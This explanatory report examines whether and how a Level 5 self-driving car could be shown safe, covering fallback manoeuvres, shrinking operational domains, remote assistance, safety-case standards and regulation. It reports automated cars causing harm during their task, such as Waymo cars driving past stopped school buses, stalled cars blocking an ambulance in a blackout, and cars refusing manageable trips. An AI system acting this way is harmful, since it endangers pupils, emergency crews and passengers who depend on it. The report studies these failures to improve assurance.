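| Response | When it is safe | When it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Lower speed reduces the danger, as in fog or on poor grip | Traffic behind is much faster, or the car has misread a rule |
| Take another route | The trouble is ahead, and the car can handle the turn-off | The whole district is affected |
| Wait | The car is out of the way, and the cause should pass | Other people need the space |
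| Pull over | The remaining sensors can find a clear space and guide the car into it | The verge is soft, flooded or full of cyclists |
| Stop in lane | Speeds are low, drivers behind can see the car, and moving on is worse | Fast roads, bends, tunnels, rail crossings |
| Ask a remote assistant | The car can stay safely where it is if no answer comes | The hazard needs a response within a second or two |

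When the software can't interpret a police officer's gesture at a red light, turning off before the junction may help if the car notices the officer early enough. Driving more slowly won't help. Once the car is at the stop line, it can wait briefly while it asks for advice, but a long wait blocks the traffic that the officer is trying to move.

### When stopping is the hazard

A minimal risk condition isn't necessarily safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, adopt a taxonomy that reserves the term "safe state" for a state without unreasonable risk, and a stopped car may not meet that standard. They argue that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk". Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban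 road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind, and found this unsafe under their assumptions.

Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision that gentler braking would avoid. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 40 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 70 metres to stop, 5 more than the 65 available. If the front car braked at 4 m/s² instead, it would stop in 50 metres, and the driver behind would have 20 metres to spare.

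A level crossing is a dangerous place to stop, so people learn not to drive onto the rails until there is room on the far side. A Level 5 car needs the same rule, and it also must not start across while a sensor that may be faulty or an unanswered question could make it stop halfway.

A tunnel poses the same problem over a longer distance. At 50 miles an hour, a car takes about 90 seconds to drive through a 2-kilometre tunnel. If it stops inside, it may block a lane with no shoulder, where people can't easily get away from smoke. The car should therefore check at the entrance whether it can drive all the way through. If something fails inside, driving out slowly is usually better than stopping, as long as the car can still detect the vehicle ahead. The fallback software then has to drive for a minute and a half, so it must be able to do much more than brake.

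A stopping place can also become unsafe after the car has stopped. A car at the kerb of a narrow street may cause no problem until an ambulance needs to get past. The car therefore has to keep monitoring its surroundings while parked, and it needs a way to move that doesn't depend on the function that failed.

### A domain that shrinks with the car's abilities

A car that has lost some of its ability often doesn't need to stop, because it can still drive in easier conditions. Ian Colwell and others at the University of Waterloo developed this idea in 2018. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposed that the car keep a working copy of its ODD and change it as the system's capabilities change. He also implemented the design. In one of the group's examples, described by Brettin and colleagues, a sensor failure shortens the car's detection range. The car can then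 drive only in a smaller domain, but it may still finish its trip.

The size of the smaller domain follows partly from stopping distance. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a rate a needs

v × t + v² ÷ 2a

to stop for a stationary obstacle, and this must not exceed its detection range. Suppose t is half a second and a is 5 m/s². With a range of 105 metres, the car can travel at 30 metres a second, or 67 miles an hour. If a failed sensor cuts the range to 30 metres, the limit drops to 34 miles an hour. If heavy rain cuts the range to 50 metres and braking to 4 m/s², the limit is about 40. At either speed the car would be a hazard on a freeway, so it should remove freeways from its route as well as slowing down.

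This works for losses that engineers can measure, such as range and grip, but a car with perfect sensors may still misread a scene. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022), also from Waterloo, therefore combines failure rates from earlier testing with evidence gathered on the road. Some of that evidence comes from comparing the lane markings and landmarks the car detects with those on its map.

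Suppose tests found that lane detection fails on 1% of clear stretches and 20% of foggy ones, and that the detected lines do not match the map in 90% of failures and 5% of successful detections. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that detection has failed after a mismatch is 15% in clear weather and 82% in fog. A car might therefore ignore a single mismatch on a clear day but slow down at once in fog.

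Sun tested the method in simulation and on recordings from a university shuttle bus, with fog, rain and snow added to some of the images. In both tests, someone had to mark areas as outside the ODD so that the method's results could be checked against a known answer. A Level 5 developer could instead mark stretches where perception failed. But the method needs failure rates from testing, which don't exist for untested conditions, and its map comparison doesn't help on an unmapped road.

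### Does such a car have an ODD after all?

Suppose a car sold as Level 5 will not drive when the snow is deeper than 10 cm. A sceptic could point out that this limit is as sharp as any in a Level 4 specification. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) states that automated vehicles, except those at Level 5, are not designed to function throughout the whole operational domain. The sceptic would reply that this exception is empty, because the car's software imposes a limit that its makers did not specify.

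Whether the sceptic is right depends on why the car restricts itself. If its radar has failed, the restriction is a response to a breakdown. A car with broken headlights shouldn't be driven at night either, but that doesn't mean it was designed only for daylight. If the snow would also stop a typical driver, SAE International's definition doesn't require the car to drive in it.

The argument holds when a fully working car regularly won't drive in conditions that typical drivers manage. An unexpected failure on some road doesn't change a car's level, but developers choose the threshold at which the software stops driving. If they know that this threshold prevents the car from driving in 12 cm of snow, and they sell it anyway, they have designed a car with a snow limit.

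A learned monitor makes this harder to judge because the developers may not know its limits. Once they can see a pattern in the fleet's logs, they no longer have that excuse and should either improve the car or declare the limit and call the car Level 4. SAE doesn't require this, but without a rule like this a company could avoid having an ODD by not writing one down.

A written limit is more useful than a boundary set by the software, even if both cover the same conditions. A regulator can read a written limit before the car goes on sale, and a passenger can check it against the forecast. A boundary set by the software can change with every update, and it protects people only if the software accurately estimates what it can handle. If the software overestimates how well it can drive in snow, for example, it will also set the boundary too wide.

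Like a completion rate, a limit on refused trips can't be a single national percentage. Suppose a fleet refuses one in every 1,000 trips that a typical driver could manage, and all the refusals fall on the 2% of trips with snow on the road. The fleet then refuses 5% of snowy trips. A household near Duluth that makes 200 such trips in a winter would lose ten of them, and a household in Phoenix would lose none.

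A car that refuses every unlit gravel road could have the same national refusal rate, if those roads make up one trip in 1,000. That car still has an ODD limit, even if it rarely matters. A reasonable test would therefore let the car refuse occasional trips in any class of manageable conditions, at a rate stated for each class, but not every trip in a class. The test should count trips abandoned partway separately, because a passenger left on a dark county road is much worse off than one who never set out.

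### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote assistant first and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

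Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

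*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes a stalled car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying its arrival by 40 minutes, and another car that blocked a crew heading to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had suspended rides by then, but this did not clear the streets of cars.

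The two accounts differ on how often first responders moved cars themselves. The city documented at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA concedes that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but that uncertainty doesn't apply to the ambulance delay.

Waymo traced the delays to confirmation rules from its early deployment, which had worked in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. These explanations are compatible, because asking for confirmation before crossing a dark junction is a reasonable precaution for one car but can block the streets when hundreds of cars do it at once. A comment from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if remote assistants treat each car separately.

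Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should reduce queues, but it also removes some human checks, so the cars must interpret dark junctions well enough without them. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test those plans. CPUC (2026) reports that Waymo supplied further information in May, at the request of CPUC staff, about protecting riders during operational disruptions.

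### School buses and fire engines

The cars in San Francisco stood still for too long, but in September 2025 some Waymo cars moved too soon around school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. These cars stopped, then drove on while the signals were still active.

The cause was a conflict between waiting for school buses and keeping out of their way, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and make it drive off.

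NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo corrected the software between 5 and 17 November and reported a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The case complicates fallback planning because the feature that caused the fault was meant to prevent blocked roads. An engineer who makes stopped cars move off more readily could reintroduce the fault.

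The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading pupils. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car had already taken the safe action by stopping, and requesting help led it to drive on.

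NHTSA (2026) described a wider pattern in a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026. It wrote that driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter gives no counts and names no company, so it can't show how common these failures are. NHTSA calls the failure a "functional insufficiency" and denies that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

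Safety engineers use that term for a system that is inadequate even though nothing in it has broken, a case that SAE's list of Level 5 triggers leaves out. NHTSA asked developers to present their solutions at meetings it would schedule by the end of July. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has begun work on performance standards and on its first major guidance for developers since 2017.

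### What a remote assistant can do

A remote assistant advises the car without driving it, for instance by identifying an object, approving a path round road works or drawing waypoints for the car to follow. This suits a slow, puzzling scene such as a blocked street, but help would come too late if a child ran into the road, because the car would have to brake before anyone could read its request for help.

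Some designs let a remote safety operator take over decisions and control instead of only giving advice. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues tried an onboard monitor that makes this transfer when needed, both in a laboratory and in parcel delivery. This gives a struggling vehicle more help but makes it more dependent on its connection.

If a car loses its connection to a remote operator halfway through a construction site that it can't handle alone, the operator can no longer control it, and its own software may be unable to stop it well there. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that a vehicle use remote help only where it can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection, using a separate system built for that purpose. An ISO standard instead makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system. The separate system is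 attractive for Level 5 because finding a safe place to stop is a narrower task than driving, but it would have to work on every road where the car might request help.

Outsiders know little about how often cars need help from remote assistants. US Senator Markey questioned seven companies in February, and they refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene (Markey, 2026). An assessor could not check a limit such as advice on no more than one trip in 100 without those figures. Markey also found that the companies' standards for staff qualifications and connection delays varied widely.

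In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, published a voluntary best practice for training remote assistants at Levels 4 and 5. AVSC (2026) lists baseline, recurrent and remedial training, performance tests, interface design and staff well-being. These measures could make a wrong answer like the one in Austin less likely, although investigators have not yet determined why the assistant gave it. Streetsblog calls for limits on what an assistant may authorise, a log of each action and a quick way to withdraw that authority.

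Training can't shorten a queue, however. Suppose 40 assistants serve 800 cars and take 30 seconds per question, so they can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a question about once an hour and gets an answer almost immediately. In a blackout, each car sends a new question after every six minutes of driving, so questions at first arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. The queue grows until each car waits four minutes for every six it drives, which leaves about 320 cars standing still. If the fleet doubles and the staff doesn't, each car waits 14 minutes for every six it drives, and about 1,120 cars are standing still.

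A worldwide fleet would need few assistants on an ordinary day but a great many in a disaster. Suppose ten million cars each drove an hour a day and had one question every ten hours, and each question took about half a minute of an assistant's time. The fleet would generate a million questions a day, enough to fill about 1,000 eight-hour shifts. If an earthquake struck a city while 200,000 of these cars were on its roads, and each had a question every six minutes, that city alone would need nearly 17,000 assistants at once. They would have to know its language, signs and traffic law.

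Even that many assistants might not be able to reach the cars. The San Francisco blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many rural roads never have a reliable signal. A Level 5 car has to drive on those roads too, so it needs to be able to get out of the way without help.

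## Writing the safety case and putting it to a regulator

A manufacturer with a testable claim, a set of monitors, a driving record and a fallback plan still has to combine them into a safety case, a single argument that outsiders can check. Several standards and guides explain how to write one. Nearly all start from the operational design domain (ODD), so a Level 5 manufacturer has to work out which requirements still make sense when the domain is unlimited.

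### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. It applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they could lead to harm.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A parked lorry in clear view | Low sun behind a traffic light, which blinds the camera |
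| Unknown | A carnival float of a kind nobody has recorded, which the car passes safely | A lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site, before any engineer had thought of one |

Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design and testing the result. They search for unknown ones by analysis and driving, then argue that any they haven't found add an acceptably small risk.

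A Level 4 team can also reduce both kinds of hazard by restricting what the car does. If low sun blinds the camera, the team can exclude the hour before sunset from the ODD. A Level 5 team can't, because typical drivers can drive during that hour, so it has to improve the camera or add another sensor. The four areas still apply to an unlimited domain, but the unknown ones are much larger and the easiest remedy is unavailable.

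### UL 4600 and York's guidance

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is largely a list of topics that a safety case has to address. It sets no acceptable crash rate and prescribes no particular test. The manufacturer has to argue that its description of the ODD is complete enough, that the vehicle copes if it leaves the ODD, and that surprises in service lead to corrections.

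An unlimited ODD could be described in one word, and the vehicle would hardly ever leave it. The list of topics is still useful because people outside the company wrote it, so an assessor can compare it with the manufacturer's description of the target operational domain and look for omissions.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what happens outside the domain. It divides the top claim into two parts, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains so outside it. The context includes an "operational domain model", which for cars is usually the ODD.

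The domain model is meant to reduce the number of scenarios that the system may have to deal with, which an unlimited model cannot do. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment such as an urban street, so even a limited domain contains hazards that no one has identified. They want developers to keep these unidentified hazards to a minimum and to design systems that can adapt safely to unplanned events.

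One stage of the guidance covers operation outside the context. The developers describe the conditions there, identify the hazards, choose a strategy that minimises risk, and show that it works. They also have to show that the vehicle recognises when it is approaching or crossing the boundary in either direction. For each case, they check whether the vehicle could recognise this too early, too late or incorrectly, or keep using an outdated answer for too long.

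The vehicle may measure the boundary indirectly. In one of the guidance's examples, a car has a rainfall limit, and its engineers treat the rapid setting of the automatic wipers as the sign that it has reached the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch to that setting before the rain reaches the limit.

For a Level 5 car, little remains outside the operating context except conditions such as floods and white-outs. A manufacturer would do better to apply this stage's checks to the limit of what the car can handle at a given moment, instead of to the edge of the context. If it only wrote a page about floods and skipped the rest of the stage, the safety case would lose the part that shows the car can tell when to stop.

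This boundary is harder to test because no instrument measures it. The test team has to test with situations in which it already knows the driving model fails, and these may differ from the ones that will cause trouble later.

Hawkins and colleagues also assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", and they cover only work done before deployment. This leaves the definition and the work after deployment to a Level 5 manufacturer.

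Two newer ISO documents offer limited help. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) is the British edition of ISO/TS 5083, which gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of an automated driving system. BSI gives its scope as Level 3 and Level 4 features, so a Level 5 manufacturer can use its methods but can't cite it as guidance written for a Level 5 vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training and test data. Without an ODD, a team has to derive its data requirements from the description of the target operational domain, so anything missing from that description is likely to be missing from the training set too.

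### A skeleton for the fifty states

The skeleton below uses the earlier claim about driving throughout the United States. Its top claim could read, "With software release 12, this model of car is acceptably safe on every public road in the fifty states, in all conditions that the reference driver could manage, for the next twelve months."

At Level 4, the context for this claim would be the ODD. At Level 5, the context is the region, the reference driver, the exceptions for floods and similar conditions, the limits on crash rates, and a forecast of where customers will drive. The time limit forces the manufacturer to renew the argument as roads and traffic change.

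| Subclaim | What a Level 4 case would cite | What could replace it at Level 5 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has described the conditions well enough | The ODD, as a list of limits | A description of the target operational domain, with an estimate of what it omits | Surveys of roads and weather; rates of new event types |
| 2. The car handles known hazards | Hazards that can occur inside the ODD | Hazards in the description, plus general ones such as hitting any solid object | Hazard analysis, simulation, track tests |
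| 3. Unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough | The ODD, which keeps out many unfamiliar conditions | A limit on harm from events of new types | Tests with withheld and secret types; records of surprises |
| 4. The car recognises when it can't cope | Detection of the ODD's edge | A comparison of the car's present ability with the road ahead | Monitor tests, deliberate sensor failures |
| 5. The fallback works wherever the car needs it | Stopping places inside the ODD | A strategy for every class of road, including roads without a phone signal | Tests at tunnels, level crossings and soft verges |
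| 6. Crashes are rare enough | Miles driven inside the ODD | Separate rates by region, road type and weather, weighted by expected use | Road miles, weighted simulation, earlier evidence |
| 7. The case stays true after release | Checks inside an ODD that the operator can shrink | Checks across the whole region, with a power to restrict or suspend driving | Indicators from the fleet and from outside |

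In most rows, the Level 5 manufacturer has to rely on an estimate where the Level 4 manufacturer can rely on its own decision. For example, a Level 4 company can decide that its cars won't drive on snow, but a Level 5 company has to estimate how often its cars will encounter snow, how well they will drive on it and whether they will detect when they can't. An error in any of these estimates weakens the safety case.

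An assessor can test the skeleton against a single journey, such as the January trip from Duluth to a cabin on a gravel road. Subclaim 1 fails if the description leaves out unmarked gravel under 8 cm of snow. Subclaim 5 fails if the car's only fallback is to pull onto a verge hidden by snow. Subclaim 6 fails if the crash rate for rural winter roads is based on a few thousand miles, even if the national rate is based on a billion. This finds gaps quickly, but passing on one journey is weak evidence about others.

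Hawkins and colleagues mark points in a safety case where developers have to justify their confidence. One is the list of hazardous scenarios, which needs a separate argument that it is complete and correct. In a Level 5 case, this argument matters more than the list, because a reader can check every hazard on the list without learning which ones are missing.

### The weakest step

Subclaim 3, that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough, is the hardest to support. Once engineers identify a hazardous scenario, it counts as known, so the evidence about those still unknown is always indirect. A Level 4 manufacturer must support this subclaim too, but can make that easier by choosing a quieter domain.

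A manufacturer could turn it into a number by multiplying four estimates:

injury crashes from unknown hazards = events of new types × share the model mishandles × share of those that the monitor and fallback don't catch × share of the rest that injure someone.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 events of new types in a million miles. The model mishandles 10% of them, the monitor and fallback miss 5% of those, and 1% of the missed events injure somebody. The fleet would then have 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 injury crashes per million miles from new types of event. That is less than a tenth of Waymo's total injury-crash rate in any of its five areas, so an assessor might accept it.

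| Assumption | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.05 |
| The model mishandles 30% of new types, not 10% | 0.15 |
| The monitor and fallback miss 50% of the mishandled events, not 5% | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.5 |

Both changes are plausible. The 10% would come from types of event that the team could name and withhold from training, and real surprises may be stranger. The 5% is the miss rate on events the model mishandles, but a team might measure it on all unfamiliar events because those are easier to stage. If the monitor uses the model's internal signals, it will tend to fail when the model does.

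The manufacturer could instead measure the product of the four estimates directly. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would need to drive about 60 million miles without an injury crash from an unknown hazard to show with 95% confidence that such crashes occur less than 0.05 times per million miles. Large fleets can drive that far, but the result would apply only to the mix of conditions they drove in. The manufacturer also has to decide whether each injury crash came from an unknown hazard, and after a crash almost any hazard looks foreseeable. It should therefore date every version of its hazard list and count a hazard as unknown if it was missing from the version in force on the day of the crash.

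The claim is easier to examine if the team divides unknown hazards by what makes them dangerous. Some are solid objects in the car's path, and a path check using radar or another range sensor can protect against many of these without recognising them. Others depend on meaning, like a police officer's gesture or a hand-held sign, and there may be nothing for the car to hit. Others concern the ground, such as a road surface that looks intact after floodwater has washed away the soil beneath it. The team may have good evidence about unknown objects but hardly any about unknown meanings or ground. A single figure for all unknown hazards would hide this difference, so subclaim 3 should have a separate part for each kind.

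### All at once or in stages

A manufacturer could claim Level 5 for the whole region from the first day of sales. Or it could start with a bounded domain, widen it in stages and call it unlimited once the only exclusions left are floods and other conditions that would stop a typical driver.

There are good engineering reasons to aim at the whole domain from the start. A company that begins in one city may build a system that depends on that city's maps, depots, phone coverage and sunshine, and then have to replace much of it for rural roads. A team whose first design has to handle gravel is less likely to build in such dependencies. Aiming at the whole domain also produces a single safety argument for one product, whereas a company that widens its domain in thirty stages may end up with thirty arguments, some of them about software it no longer uses.

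Before release, nobody has a large record of the car driving everywhere without supervision, so the assessor would need very strong confidence from other evidence. A mistake would affect every kind of road in the region at once.

The staged strategy limits this harm and also tests the company's predictions. Before each expansion, the team can write down how many new types of event it expects, how often the car will request help and how often it will crash. If these predictions keep proving accurate, an assessor has some reason to trust the next one. The whole-domain strategy offers only one such test, after the public has bought the cars.

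The European Union has widened its approval rules in a similar way. It has allowed driverless vehicles for certain uses since 2022, under exemptions that limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated parking, at no more than 30 km/h.

A record of successful stages can mislead, because companies usually begin with the easiest places. Suppose a country has 50 regions and the system would fail in ten of them. A company that expands from the easiest region to the hardest will succeed 40 times in a row before its first failure. If it chose regions at random, the chance of succeeding in the first ten would be about 8%. Ten successes in randomly chosen regions are therefore better evidence about the remaining regions than 40 successes in the easiest ones.

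A car with a very large ODD still checks for the edge of that ODD and stops there. In the final step, the company declares the domain unlimited, removes this check and relies on the car's estimate of its own ability. No earlier stage has tested the car without the check, even if the ODD already covers 99.9% of trips.

On balance, the staged strategy is better for release, but the company should design for the whole domain and gather evidence from all of it. It could send test cars with safety drivers to randomly chosen regions long before it sells rides there. It could also run the ability estimate silently while the ODD check is active, and record whether the estimate would have stopped the car in time whenever the car was about to struggle. A company that has done neither has little basis for removing the last limits.

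### Monitoring after release

Even a well-supported safety case may be wrong. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* quotes Stefano Ammirati, a director at the international motoring federation, saying that the true test will come from operational experience. For a Level 5 car, this means some of the evidence about rare conditions will come from customers' trips, so the manufacturer needs a way to find out quickly when part of its argument has failed.

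UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that the manufacturer ties to particular claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. A total crash count is less useful because it rises only after crashes happen and doesn't show which claim failed.

| Claim | Indicator | Invented trigger |
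|---|---|---|
| The description omits little | New event types per 10,000 events, by state and road type | Twice the predicted rate |
| The monitor catches the model's mistakes | Near misses with no earlier alarm | More than 5% in a quarter |
| The car stops for school buses | Illegal passes per 10 million miles | Ten in a month |
| The fallback finds suitable places | Stops in a traffic lane that last over two minutes | One in 100,000 trips |
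| Customers drive where the company expected | Share of miles on snow, on gravel and in fog | 50% above forecast |

The last row is especially important for Level 5 because customers choose where the car goes. If they travel on snow more than the company forecast, the crash rate in the safety case will be wrong even though the car drives as well as before.

Triggers based on monthly counts work poorly for rare conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a month and the safety case allows one illegal pass of a school bus per 10 million miles, or an average of five a month. A trigger set at ten passes a month would give a false alarm in about 3% of months at that limit and would catch a tripled rate in about 93%. Now suppose the rate triples only on gravel roads, which make up 1% of the miles. The fleet would average 0.15 passes a month there, so the first would take nearly seven months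 to appear on average. The company should investigate a single event on those roads instead of waiting for ten.

Because a car can't log what it fails to detect, the manufacturer also needs reports from outside sources such as police, school districts and fire departments.

European law already requires vehicles to record some of the necessary data. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a fully automated vehicle must record emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures, minimal risk manoeuvres and every request it sends to a remote operator. The new UN rules also cover the manufacturer's own processes. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, manufacturers would have to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the results to refine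 their list of hazards.

### Restricting or withdrawing approval

When an indicator fails at Level 4, the operator or regulator can remove the affected conditions from the ODD, so that the cars stop driving on snow, for example, but continue everywhere else. If a regulator bans a Level 5 car from snowy counties because it drives badly on snow, the manufacturer should withdraw the Level 5 claim until it has fixed the problem. The manufacturer might argue that the ban leaves the level unchanged, because SAE International allows a Level 5 car to have geographical limits for legal reasons. But this limit is technical in substance, even though a regulator imposed it.

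The safety case should state in advance what each trigger leads to. A new type of event might lead to an investigation, a doubled crash rate on one class of road to a restriction, and a fault in the braking software to an immediate suspension. The manufacturer's engineers will be under pressure to explain away a bad result, so they shouldn't decide alone.

Suspension can cause harm too, especially to people who can't drive and depend on the car. Returning to the previous software release is often less disruptive and may work well if an update caused the problem, but it doesn't work if the world has changed, because the older software probably handles the change no better.

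A government usually announces a new road sign before putting it up, which gives a Level 5 company time to collect pictures, retrain the model and test it. But the company has to follow these announcements across its whole region. The United States has roughly 3,000 counties, and if each changed one traffic rule a year, the company would have about eight changes to assess every day. A new kind of vehicle can appear without announcement, as electric scooters did, so the company may first learn of it from a cluster of unfamiliar objects in the fleet's logs.

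Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to a monitor's alert, assess its impact and correct the problem. Each correction produces a new version of the software, and the team has to review the evidence for it. The European rules require a software identification number that links the version in a vehicle to its approval, so an assessor can check whether vehicles on the road are running the approved version.

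### Could a regulator approve an unlimited domain?

Most current rules have no route for approving a Level 5 car, though their reasons differ.

| Rules | Status at the end of 2026 | Approval of an unlimited domain |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June; each country decides how to apply it | Unclear |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | In its objection period | Unclear |
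| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | No |
| Germany's Road Traffic Act | In force | No, because an authority must approve a defined operating area |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full scheme still to come | Possible in principle |
| China's GB 44721 | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 | No, because it covers only Levels 3 and 4 |
| US federal standards | Standards for automated driving in preparation | No federal approval to apply for |

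### The United Nations rules

A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the work, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

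The regulation relies on a safety case instead of numerical limits. Sidley reports that the January draft contained general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative ones. The draft also required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other traffic. A Level 5 manufacturer could perhaps name a whole country as the geographic limit and describe the country's full range of conditions under the other headings. Neither Sidley's account nor *ADS* (2026), a summary by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, mentions a ban on this. But two summaries are weak evidence on such a specific legal point, and the requirement to describe geographic limits suggests that the drafters expected there to be some.

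GlobalAutoRegs also describes a proposed amendment to the safety-case provisions that concerns dependencies between the attributes of an ODD and between their values. For example, a car might be fit for heavy rain at 30 miles an hour but only for light rain at 60. A Level 5 car has no such limits by design, but its safe speed still depends on the rain, so its safety case would need the same information.

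The parallel UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

Mutual recognition could be a problem for a vehicle with an unlimited domain. A brake that works in Spain will generally work in Norway, but a car's safe driving in Spain is weak evidence that it can handle a Norwegian winter. An authority that approved a car for all conditions would therefore need evidence from every country where the approval might apply, or a way to limit its approval to the places it had examined.

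GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group responsible for the rules expects at least two rounds of amendments. It also lists safety cases, monitoring in service and "SAE J3016-2026" among the topics for the group's session in The Hague, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. The last item suggests that regulators are preparing for a new edition of the SAE levels.

### Europe and China

Article 1 of the EU's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that travel a predefined route between fixed points, and automated parking. A recital adds that vehicles under the regulation can operate only within this scope. The regulation defines an automated driving system as one that performs the driving task in a specific ODD. It requires the system to recognise the boundaries of that ODD, anticipate leaving it and stop when it reaches the boundary.

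An applicant might propose an entire country as the predefined area, since Article 1 sets no maximum size. The list of conditions a vehicle must recognise also qualifies geography with "if applicable". But the vehicle would still need some ODD boundaries, so the approval would be for Level 4 over a very large area. Member States do not have to predefine any areas, and they keep the right to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic.

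The definition of "unreasonable risk" compares the overall risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A national average can hide bad results on icy mountain roads, so an authority would have to require separate comparisons for such conditions.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required an approved operating area of particular public roads, in addition to a permit for the vehicle. A technical supervisor must also be available to deactivate the vehicle or approve certain manoeuvres. A company that wanted to cover all of Germany would need approvals across sixteen states, and those approvals would still cover only a defined area.

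Of the laws compared here, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 looks the easiest to adapt to a Level 5 claim. A vehicle passes its self-driving test if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally in the locations and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself. The test does not rule out a vehicle meant for every road in Great Britain in all manageable weather, but the applicant would have to show that the vehicle passes in all of those conditions. Ministers must base their safety principles on a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act also lets the authorities vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, so they could restrict a car that turned out to have a weakness.

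China's mandatory standard covers only vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will extend from new vehicle types to all types on 1 July 2028. The standard does not ban Level 5, but a manufacturer could not use compliance with it to support a Level 5 claim. If the manufacturer declared the car Level 4 instead, it would have to state the limits of the car's operating domain.

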